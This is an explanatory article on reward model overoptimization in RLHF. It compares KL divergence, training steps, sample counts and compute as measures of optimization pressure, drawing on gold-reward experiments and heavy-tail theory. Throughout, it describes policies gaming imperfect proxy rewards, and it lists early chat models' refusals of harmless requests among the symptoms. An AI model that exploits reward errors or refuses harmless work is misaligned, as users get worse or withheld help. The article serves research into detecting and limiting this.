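# Alternatives to KL divergence for measuring how hard a policy has been optimized

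## What an overoptimization curve shows and what its horizontal axis is for

In machine learning, overoptimization is the stage at which a model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. It is a persistent problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn text predictors into chat assistants. They collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, so past some point further gains in score come from its errors, and the responses get worse. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the common signs in early chat models, including stock phrases, hedging, over-apologizing and refusals of harmless requests.

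An overoptimization curve plots quality against the amount of optimization. "Amount of optimization" has no plain meaning, unlike quality, which is hard to measure but which most people roughly understand. Researchers therefore have to choose a quantity to represent it on the horizontal axis. They usually choose the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. The alternatives include training steps, the score gained so far, other distances between distributions, and the reward model's uncertainty about its own scores.

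A policy is a model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the base policy is that distribution before optimization. The proxy reward is the score the developer optimizes, usually the output of a learned reward model. The gold reward is the score an experimenter treats as the truth. The axis is the quantity plotted horizontally, and the peak is the point in a run where gold reward is highest.

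### The gold-reward experiment

To plot true quality directly, an experimenter would need fresh human judgements at every point of every run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model instead of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work at OpenAI and treated its score as the true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averages zero and scaled the gold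 scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

The design shows only overoptimization caused by the gap between the proxy and gold models. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show any gap between the gold model and what people really want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the design from open models with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in half of the setup flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF course describes an Anthropic version without a larger model, which splits the human preference data in two, trains a reward model on each half, optimizes against one and scores with both. This version stays closer to human data, but two reward models of the same size and kind probably make some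 of the same errors, which the curve cannot show.

### Best-of-n, PPO and the KL divergence

Gao and colleagues used two optimization methods. The first, best-of-n, involves no training. It draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means harder selection. The second, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and changes the model's weights a little at a time so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The natural measure of optimization is n for best-of-n and the number of training steps for PPO. There is no obvious way to convert one to the other, but KL divergence puts both methods on a common scale.

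It is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the log of how much likelier each response has become:

KL = average of log [ optimized probability ÷ base probability ]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the base policy produces each half the time. After optimization, the better one has probability 0.75 and the worse one 0.25. The better response is now 1.5 times as likely, and the natural log of 1.5 is 0.405. The worse response is half as likely, and the natural log of 0.5 is −0.693. The KL divergence is the average of these logs, weighted by the optimized policy's probabilities, which is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131 nats (the unit for natural logs).

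The average is taken over the optimized policy's responses, so a response that used to be very rare and is now common adds a lot to it, and one that the policy no longer produces adds nothing. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate the average from samples. They draw responses from the optimized policy, compute the log-probability that each of the two models assigns to every token, subtract, sum over the tokens and average over the responses.

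For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no sampling:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. It grows slowly because each further nat requires nearly three times as many draws. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts already took about 700 GPU-hours.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true value. In the two-response example, the optimized policy is exactly best-of-2, because the worse response survives only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0.193 nats, but the exact figure is 0.131. As n grows, the exact value levels off at log 2, or 0.693, while the formula keeps rising without limit. The error arises because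 the same response can be drawn more than once. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. That condition will often hold for long free-form answers but will fail for multiple-choice answers.

RLHF also uses KL in its training objective. The standard objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is the average proxy reward minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the base policy. The exact solution is called exponential tilting. It multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(proxy reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With a proxy reward of 1 for the better response, 0 for the worse and λ = 0.91, the two factors are 3 and 1, which again gives the example's probabilities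 of 0.75 and 0.25. Best-of-n and tilting generally give different policies when there are many responses, but with only two, every policy that favours the better one is a tilt. PPO with this penalty moves the policy towards the tilted one but may not reach it.

### The shape of the curve

Under both methods the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, flattened and, given enough optimization, fell. One question in the best-of-n runs was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the top response by proxy score was a sentence about the swirling air of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores on single questions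 fluctuate like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

To describe that average, Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. They used the root because KL behaves like a squared distance: for small moves, going twice as far in the same direction costs about four times the KL. The gold reward R then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

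where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. In the best-of-n form α is the gain in gold reward per unit of d at the very start, and β sets how quickly that gain wears away. The peak lies at d = α/2β. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration. Gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats, with a value of 1, and is back at the base policy's level by d = 4, or 16 nats. In the RL form the decline is gentler. The peak lies where log d = α/β − 1, and gold reward returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, against 4 times for best-of-n. Since β multiplies a different function in each form, a β from one method says nothing about a β from the other.

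Gao and colleagues also interpreted the constants α and β. Part of any proxy's variation is noise, and selecting for high proxy reward partly selects for that noise, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward from the beginning. They measure this loss as the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α. They attribute β mostly to a different failure, in which optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. β fell smoothly as proxies got larger, which fits this interpretation. In the RL runs, a single α worked for all proxy sizes. The interpretation of α is less secure, because it assumes that proxy reward grows linearly with d, and the researchers could not find a satisfactory fit for proxy reward at all.

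They chose both forms by testing candidates against the data. They settled on the best-of-n form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The RL form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the base policy, but a version without this defect extrapolated worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the square root. It assumes that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that the base policy picks responses without regard to them. For any positive number t, a standard inequality then limits the gain in gold reward to K/t + tσ²/2, where K is the KL divergence. Minimizing this over t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K). At 2 nats, no policy can have gained more than two standard deviations of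 gold reward, however good its proxy. The ceiling accounts for the early rise in proportion to d, but it does not by itself produce a fall.

### Why KL became the standard axis

The most practical reason is that anyone with the two models can compute KL without gold labels, including a developer in a real training run who has no gold model. KL applies equally to policies trained in other ways. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) estimates it from sampled responses for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For best-of-n, KL takes even less computation because the formula requires only n.

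Training code also often computes KL already, because a KL penalty against a reference policy is, according to Lambert, the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026. He adds that researchers watch KL closely during training and use it to compare runs, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. Beirami and colleagues note that people also take a small KL as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities.

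Using KL, Gao and colleagues obtained smooth curves within one method, and the curves' constants changed regularly with the size of the proxy. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. When they varied the weight of the KL penalty in PPO, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They warned that this last result could be sensitive to the training settings.

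Coste and colleagues called KL on a square-root scale "common practice" in 2023. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues, who used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, still called the best-of-n formula the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate". In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested reward models that give their verdicts as text, and compared the resulting policies at matched training steps instead.

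### Two uses of an axis

One use of the axis is to decide when to stop optimizing. A developer running a single method wants to halt near the peak but has no gold reward to show where it is. The developer needs an axis on which the peak falls at a predictable value, so that a value from an earlier experiment carries over to the next run. The axis must also keep increasing as optimization goes on. Its units otherwise hardly matter. KL and its square root work equally well, and so would a step count if the peak always came at the same step. Aouad and colleagues consider this use when they ask how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. They conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data would justify roughly 2.3 more nats. Their experiments instead tested a related prediction about how the height of the peak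 grows with the data.

The other use is to compare methods, for example by plotting best-of-n and PPO together to see which has the higher gold reward at the same point on the axis, or whose gold reward starts to decline first. The answer can depend on the point chosen. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, the policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge was ahead at step 460, with a rating of 542 against 501, although the policy trained against a purpose-trained judge had earlier reached 803. Unlike deciding when to stop, comparing methods requires equal values on the axis to represent equal amounts of optimization for every method. Gao and colleagues, whose paper did much to make KL the usual axis, advised against using it for such comparisons because KL grows very differently as optimization increases in RL and best-of-n.

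## Where KL divergence works as an axis and where it fails

To judge that advice, we need to decide what an axis must do. Its two uses, stopping and comparing, suggest four tests for KL and every alternative.

The axis should rise with optimization. Otherwise a developer can train past the peak in gold reward without seeing the axis change. Developers should also be able to measure the axis without gold labels. It should put the peaks of different methods at similar values, so that a stopping point found with one method carries over to another. Finally, it should distinguish changes to the policy that help from those that harm. No axis can do this fully without gold labels, since it would then be a measure of gold reward. But an axis can do it partly, for example by rising faster when the policy moves towards responses on which the proxy tends to be wrong.

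### When the choice of axis matters

A sweep is a series of policies that differ in one setting, such as n or the number of training steps. Within a single sweep, the choice of axis doesn't affect the result. The earlier best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats on a KL axis and n = 147 on an axis that counts draws. All three values refer to the same policy, which has a gold reward of 1 on every plot.

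This holds for any two measures that both increase along the sweep. Plotting against either one shows the same policies in the same order with the same gold rewards, and only the spacing changes. In the example, gold reward returns to the base policy's level at d = 4, which is only twice the value at the peak but corresponds to about 24 million draws. The decline therefore looks abrupt when plotted against d and very gradual when plotted against the number of draws. A method whose curve falls gently may seem robust partly because of the chosen axis.

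The argument holds only if both measures keep increasing. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, KL rose fairly steadily with training steps, but under a strong KL penalty it levelled off while training continued. From that point KL can no longer substitute for the step count, and it fails the first test if the policy is still changing. The argument also assumes that the developer stops the whole sweep at one setting. Stopping every prompt at n = 100 is different from stopping every prompt at 3 nats, because the exact KL of best-of-n depends on the probabilities of the individual responses to each prompt.

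The choice of axis matters when comparing sweeps with different methods, proxies or base policies. The relationship between two measures then differs from sweep to sweep, so peaks that coincide on one axis can fall at different points on another. For example, Gao and colleagues tested policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, yet both peaked at almost the same KL. Their peaks must therefore have come at different step counts, which made KL the better axis for comparing them.

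### Different proxies

KL works less well as an axis when the proxy changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, and gold reward peaked at a higher KL. In the best-of-n formula, halving β while α stays the same moves the peak to twice the d and four times the KL. A KL limit learned with one proxy is therefore a poor guide for a proxy of a different size.

Developers sometimes replace the proxy partway through training with a new reward model trained on fresh human comparisons, which should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL formula implies if a run covers the same total d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy. Assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single proxy, so the peak moves to k times the d, or k² times the KL. They did not test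 this extrapolation, but it illustrates why the same KL can be safe in one project and far past the peak in another.

The general shape of the curve carries over to other training methods better than the position of its peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used the policy's win rate against the dataset's responses, as judged by GPT-4, in place of gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A small change to the training objective to discourage long responses altered the win rate at a given KL, but overoptimization remained and may have become worse.

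### RL against best-of-n

Comparing PPO with best-of-n led Gao and colleagues to their warning. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the base policy, while PPO starts each update from the policy the last one produced. Best-of-n's KL grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas PPO's KL, without a penalty, grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

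On a shared KL axis, best-of-n peaks and starts to decline at a lower KL than PPO. PPO may peak later because it accumulates more KL from changes that don't increase the reward, rather than because it resists overoptimization better. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward. In the earlier example of a prompt with two equally likely answers, raising the probability of the better one to 0.75 produces a KL of 0.131 nats. If each answer also comes in two equally likely wordings that both reward models score identically, and training happens to eliminate one wording of each, KL rises by another 0.693 nats, to 0.824. Both rewards are unchanged, but the policy is now more than six times as far along the KL axis. A later step is to separate the KL needed for a gain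 in proxy reward from the excess.

Conversely, small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Suppose the base policy gives some response once in a million tries, and the optimized policy gives it once in a hundred. If everything else keeps its relative probability, the KL is about 0.08 nats, less than in the two-answer example. Yet users would now regularly see a response that they would almost never have seen before, and if that response is dangerous, the small KL is misleading.

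Correcting the best-of-n formula would not reduce the mismatch between the methods. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula gives only an upper bound on the true KL, so an exact calculation would leave the best-of-n curve where it is or move it further left, away from PPO's. They propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the selected response and levels off at minus the log of that probability once n is large enough. For a selected answer with a base probability of 1%, it levels off at 4.6 nats, while the usual formula gives 8.2 nats at n = 10,000. They have not proved that their estimator is never too low on average, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests suggest that it isn't.

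After that warning, Coste and colleagues still used KL to measure the degree of optimization for both best-of-n and PPO, calculating it with the formula for best-of-n and estimating it for PPO.

Plotting different methods against KL is reasonable if KL is treated as something to keep low. Beirami and colleagues describe such plots as the customary way to compare alignment techniques, on the grounds that a policy with a small KL keeps most of the base policy's abilities. On this view, PPO's larger KL is a real disadvantage, because PPO drifts further for the same gain. I think this justifies using the plots to compare how much reward methods gain for a given drift, but the plots don't show which method has optimized the proxy harder.

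KL does provide a common scale for methods that only reweight the base policy's responses by proxy score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that under certain conditions best-of-n approaches the exponentially tilted policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a variant called best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws, and showed that its KL exceeds that of the matching tilted policy by at most 0.007 nats. These methods have no step at which unrelated changes could build up, whereas PPO changes a network's weights, and a change made for one response can affect many others.

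### The KL-penalty result

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended only on the KL reached, whatever the penalty, which seems to strongly support using KL as an axis. But at the same KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones, and so a wider gap between proxy and gold. The runs had therefore learned different policies that happened to have the same gold reward.

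A reader raised this point in an online discussion of the paper. Its first author, writing as leogao, replied that he had no great answer. He guessed that the penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something odd happens during those extra steps. He was also asked how far apart the penalized and early-stopped policies were, but did not have that measurement. Two policies can each be 10 nats from the base policy and still be very different from each other.

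The result may not be general. Expanding on the paper's warning about training settings, leogao said that the team had seen the result fail to appear under other settings, although it had also recurred in other environments. He said he was less confident in it than in the paper's other results. PPO also discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero, so an experiment with a different RL algorithm might give a different answer.

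In the same discussion, leogao said he used KL mostly because earlier work had. Someone suggested the entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, as an alternative axis. leogao expected this to give a similar but noisier graph, because entropy usually falls roughly linearly during training but fluctuates more than KL.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The strongest theoretical objection to KL concerns rare, extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. How high the proxy reward can go at a given KL then depends on whether the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Under such a distribution, enormous values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

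If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy provably exceeds the target and stays within the limit. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. Each of these rewards is at least t, so the average rises by roughly c or more. As t increases with c fixed, the policy departs from the base policy less often, and under a heavy tail the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

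With c = 10, we can work out the KL for a simple heavy tail, where the base policy exceeds x with probability 1/x², and a simple light tail, where that probability is e^(−x).

| Threshold t | KL with tail 1/x² (nats) | KL with tail e^(−x) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Under the light tail, a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats of KL divergence whatever the threshold, while under the heavy tail it requires almost none.

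If the true reward is light-tailed, the same policies barely increase it, because a light-tailed quantity cannot change much when KL is tiny. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An untouched policy and one that exploits the proxy without limit can then both be at practically zero on a KL axis, so KL fails the first test as well as the last.

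The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds them depends on how the algorithm explores. Best-of-n cannot find them at small n, because it can make no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. In the table's second row, the heavy-tailed policy makes the extreme responses 100,000 times as likely at a KL of 0.011 nats. Chi-squared divergence measures the variance of these probability ratios, and limiting it rules out the construction when the base policy's rewards have finite variance.

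Kwa and colleagues also prove a more favourable result. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Under these conditions the true reward never peaks, but experiments do find peaks with proxies that seem light-tailed. One of the theorem's assumptions therefore probably fails, most likely independence, which the researchers say seems not to hold in practice. Light tails prevent the extreme failure, but they don't make KL a reliable guide to where the true reward peaks.

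They tested two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic test than chat responses.

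They also searched directly for token sequences to which Starling gives high scores, because random samples provide little information about the far tail. The best one they found was so unlikely under Llama that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Such a large KL with almost no gain is nearly the reverse of the theorem's case. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but do not prove them. Two reward models are also a small sample, and other kinds of reward could behave differently.

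In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also observe that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. So to study heavy tails, they created them by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against these scores for up to 1,500 steps and measured gold reward with a stronger reward model. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off when they instead penalized Rényi divergences, which punish large probability ratios more.

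Raising the scores to a power, as in this experiment, leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n selects the same responses and peaks at the same KL, but the RL curve changes. It follows, though Zhang and colleagues do not say so, that no single KL value can mark the peak of both methods for every version of the proxy.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tails of proxy scores for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. This is compatible with the light-tailed results because the paper uses "heavy" in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. The variation between prompts still matters, because an average KL over all prompts can hide large differences in how hard the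 proxy has been optimized on each.

### KL relative to the amount of preference data

The best recent case for KL comes from Aouad and colleagues, whose ceiling of σ√(2K) on the gain in gold reward assumes normally distributed rewards. Other assumptions give other ceilings. For rewards between 0 and some maximum R, Aminian and colleagues give R√(K/2), which reaches R itself at 2 nats and is no use beyond that. The normal ceiling keeps growing with K, so on its own it cannot tell a developer when to stop. Aouad and colleagues therefore add a second limit, which depends on the data that trained the proxy:

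gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit has an intuitive explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and setting N = 2pM gives the formula apart from the added 1.

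This implies a different axis, KL divided by log M. A policy 4 nats from the base would score 0.63 if the proxy was trained on 600 comparisons, and 0.32 if it was trained on 300,000. If peaks fell at the same ratio, the peak for the larger dataset would come at about twice the KL. The ratio is meant to correct for differences between proxies, which plain KL handles badly, and it needs no gold labels.

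The formula is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit takes effect at 13.3 nats if p = 1 but at 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. The largest best-of-n run in the experiments, at n = 8,192, reached 8.0 nats, which is between these two limits. The formula also describes a ceiling that levels off, but it doesn't predict whether or how soon gold reward will fall after that point.

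To test the height of the peak, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their gold model. They found the highest gold reward in the sweep for each proxy, then fitted a straight line to those peaks against √(log M). The fit had an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 under both best-of-n and exponential tilting. The line still fit well when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

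That impressive fit is weaker evidence for √(log M) in particular than it seems, because a line in plain log M fits the smallest proxies about equally well. For noiseless best-of-n, the R² is 0.990 with log M and 0.992 with √(log M), and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. The square root fits clearly better only for the two larger proxies. The result is also in some tension with Gao and colleagues' finding that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance, since a smooth logarithmic law does not predict such a threshold. The newer proxies start from much stronger base models, which may explain the difference.

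The more important gap for choosing an axis is that Aouad and colleagues report the height of each method's peak but do not list the KL at which it occurred. The reward curves in their appendix cover only best-of-n. The results therefore cannot show whether the two methods peak at the same KL, or whether dividing by log M aligns the peaks of different proxies.

Even a perfect match between best-of-n and tilting would not settle the dispute over RL, because Aouad and colleagues trained no policy in these experiments and leave that to future work. For tilting, they took the 8,192 responses per prompt that they had used for best-of-n and reweighted them by proxy reward. Both methods could therefore only redistribute probability among responses that the base policy had already produced, whereas PPO's extra KL comes from updating a network's weights.

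## Counting effort by training steps, samples or compute

KL measures how far a policy has moved. A simpler approach is to count the training steps, sampled responses or compute used to move it. These counts need no gold labels and always rise during training, so they meet criteria that KL can fail under a strong penalty or heavy tails. They work less well for comparing runs, because the same amount of training can move one policy much further than another.

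### What each count measures

A training step usually means one update of the model's weights, but in RL the term is ambiguous. PPO alternates between sampling a batch of responses and updating the weights several times on that batch. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) therefore distinguishes the amount of data in each update from the amount in each round of sampling. Depending on the training code, "step 100" can mean 100 updates, or 100 rounds of sampling with 8 or 16 updates in each.

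A sample count avoids this ambiguity. In RL, it is the number of responses the policy has generated for training. When training on a fixed dataset, it is the number of examples processed. Lambert cites an earlier experiment in which gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to a separate test model after about 150,000 samples.

Compute also accounts for model size and response length. Training compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a step for Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy takes about five times as much compute as one for their 1.2-billion-parameter policy, if the batches are alike. The compute per step can also change within a run. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized policies that write very long answers even when people would prefer short ones. If answers lengthen during training, later steps take more compute, and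 plotting against compute instead of steps stretches out the end of the curve.

### How far one step moves the policy

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If 100 steps produced 1 nat, 200 would produce about 4. The square root of KL, d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so within one such run a plot against steps looks much like a plot against d.

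The quadratic growth in KL suggests that PPO kept pushing the policy in roughly the same direction. KL behaves like a squared distance, so equal steps in one direction make it grow with the square of the number of steps. Steps in random directions would mostly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

Let c be the distance the policy moves per training step, so that the total distance is d = c × steps. If gold reward peaks at d = 2, it peaks at step 200 when c is 0.01 and at step 100 when c is 0.02. Step counts are comparable between runs only if c stays the same, and several ordinary settings change it.

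The KL reached after a given number of steps also depends on the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues' larger policy had the lower KL at equal steps, although one might expect a larger model to learn more from each step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same pattern with a different kind of training, where the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones under the same settings.

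The learning rate, which scales the length of each update, has a more direct effect. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a form of RLHF that rewards varied outputs instead of penalizing KL from the base policy. Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but overoptimized at 10⁻⁶, where ordinary KL-penalized RLHF remained stable. KL between successive updates tended to grow during the maximum-entropy runs, even at low learning rates, so c can vary within a run.

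PPO and related algorithms also limit movement by clipping. They compare each token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the policy generated the response. Once that ratio has moved too far in the direction the reward favours, the token stops contributing to the update. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a limit on the KL of one update if every ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The limit is of order ε² for small steps, so halving ε cuts it to about a quarter. In practice, ratios can still leave this range, because clipping only removes the incentive to push them further out. Clipping also does not pull the policy back towards the base.

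### Collapse in steps and in samples

The clearest test of steps against samples is *Two Clocks*, by Li, Quan and colleagues (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A program checked the final answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. They studied training collapse, which they usually identified by accuracy falling to half its earlier best or by a lasting surge in gradient size. Their results therefore concern how fast policies move and break down, and may not apply to peaks in gold reward.

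They varied the number of responses per sampling round from 512 to 8,192, with eight updates per round, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule. Without clipping, runs with rounds of 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80 updates, while a run with rounds of 512 lasted 648. The small-batch run therefore lasted about ten times as long when measured in updates, but all of the runs collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 responses.

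Li and colleagues explain this by drift, the part of the movement that accumulates in a consistent direction. Their optimizer, a variant of Adam, divides each update by the typical size of the gradient, which is mostly noise. Averaging over more responses reduces the noise, so the consistent part makes up more of each update. Drift per update is then proportional to the learning rate times the square root of b, the number of responses in the update. This suggests a corrected step count:

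corrected steps = number of updates × learning rate × √b

The large-batch runs used eight times as many responses per update and √8 times the learning rate, so each of their updates should count as eight small-batch updates. Dividing 648 by 8 gives 81, just above the observed range.

With a constant batch size, the corrected count reduces to the number of updates times the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that this product predicted collapse when a policy learned from responses generated by an older copy of itself. Collapse came after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 64 at half that rate and 320 at a tenth of it. The product is exactly the same in all three cases partly because the timing was measured coarsely, with collapse recorded only when a copy of the policy was saved.

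Li and colleagues' data fit the rule less closely. They fitted a curve to 21 unclipped runs. Of these, 18 failed, 14 of them within a factor of 1.5 of the predicted sample count. Under the rule, halving the learning rate should double the number of samples before collapse, but the fitted exponents of 0.64 to 0.72 imply that it multiplies the number by only about 1.6. A statistical test rejected the alternative in which random noise causes the collapse, but did not reject the rule.

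Clipping weakens the agreement further. It made the small-batch run last twice as long before failing. Large-batch runs failed within the budget only when the learning rate was doubled, and clipping then made them last four times as long. In tests on saved models, clipping removed only about 0.5% of the large batch's tokens, but those tokens' gradient was more than half the size of the full gradient. Two runs with the same learning rate, batch size and sample count can therefore move very different distances if only one uses clipping.

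Sample counts also failed to align the runs' progress. To reach 15% accuracy, runs with rounds of 4,096 needed 1.4 times as many responses as runs with rounds of 512 at the lowest learning rates, and 2.3 times as many at the highest. The larger batches take fewer, longer steps, and in Li and colleagues' model, they need more responses because long steps overshoot on a curved surface. An overoptimization curve rises and then falls, and these experiments suggest that a sample count can align the falls of two runs but not their rises.

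### Peaks within one pass over the data

Steps are more informative for direct alignment algorithms, the methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the 2024 study of their overoptimization, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared three of them, DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three use a margin m, which compares how far training has raised the preferred response with how far it has raised the rejected one:

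m = λ × [log ratio of preferred response − log ratio of rejected response]

Each ratio is the response's current probability divided by its base probability. A smaller λ means that the policy must move further to achieve the same margin, so λ sets a loose KL budget. The algorithms differ in what they minimize:

| Algorithm | Loss for each pair | Effect of a margin above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | The loss keeps falling |
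| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss rises again |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss stays at zero |

The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of λ for each algorithm. With a small λ, most runs reached their highest win rate against the dataset's summaries within the first 25% of an epoch (one pass over the data), then declined as KL kept rising. IPO was less prone to this, and its largest model showed little or no decline.

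The dataset had 92,000 pairs and each update used 128, so an epoch was about 720 updates and a quarter of it about 180. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 150 updates, so most of these runs had peaked within about 30 updates of reaching the full rate. If the rate then stayed constant, the first quarter of the epoch accounted for only about 16% of the learning rate summed over all updates. The peak therefore came even earlier when measured by how far the policy had probably moved. Its exact position is uncertain because the researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run.

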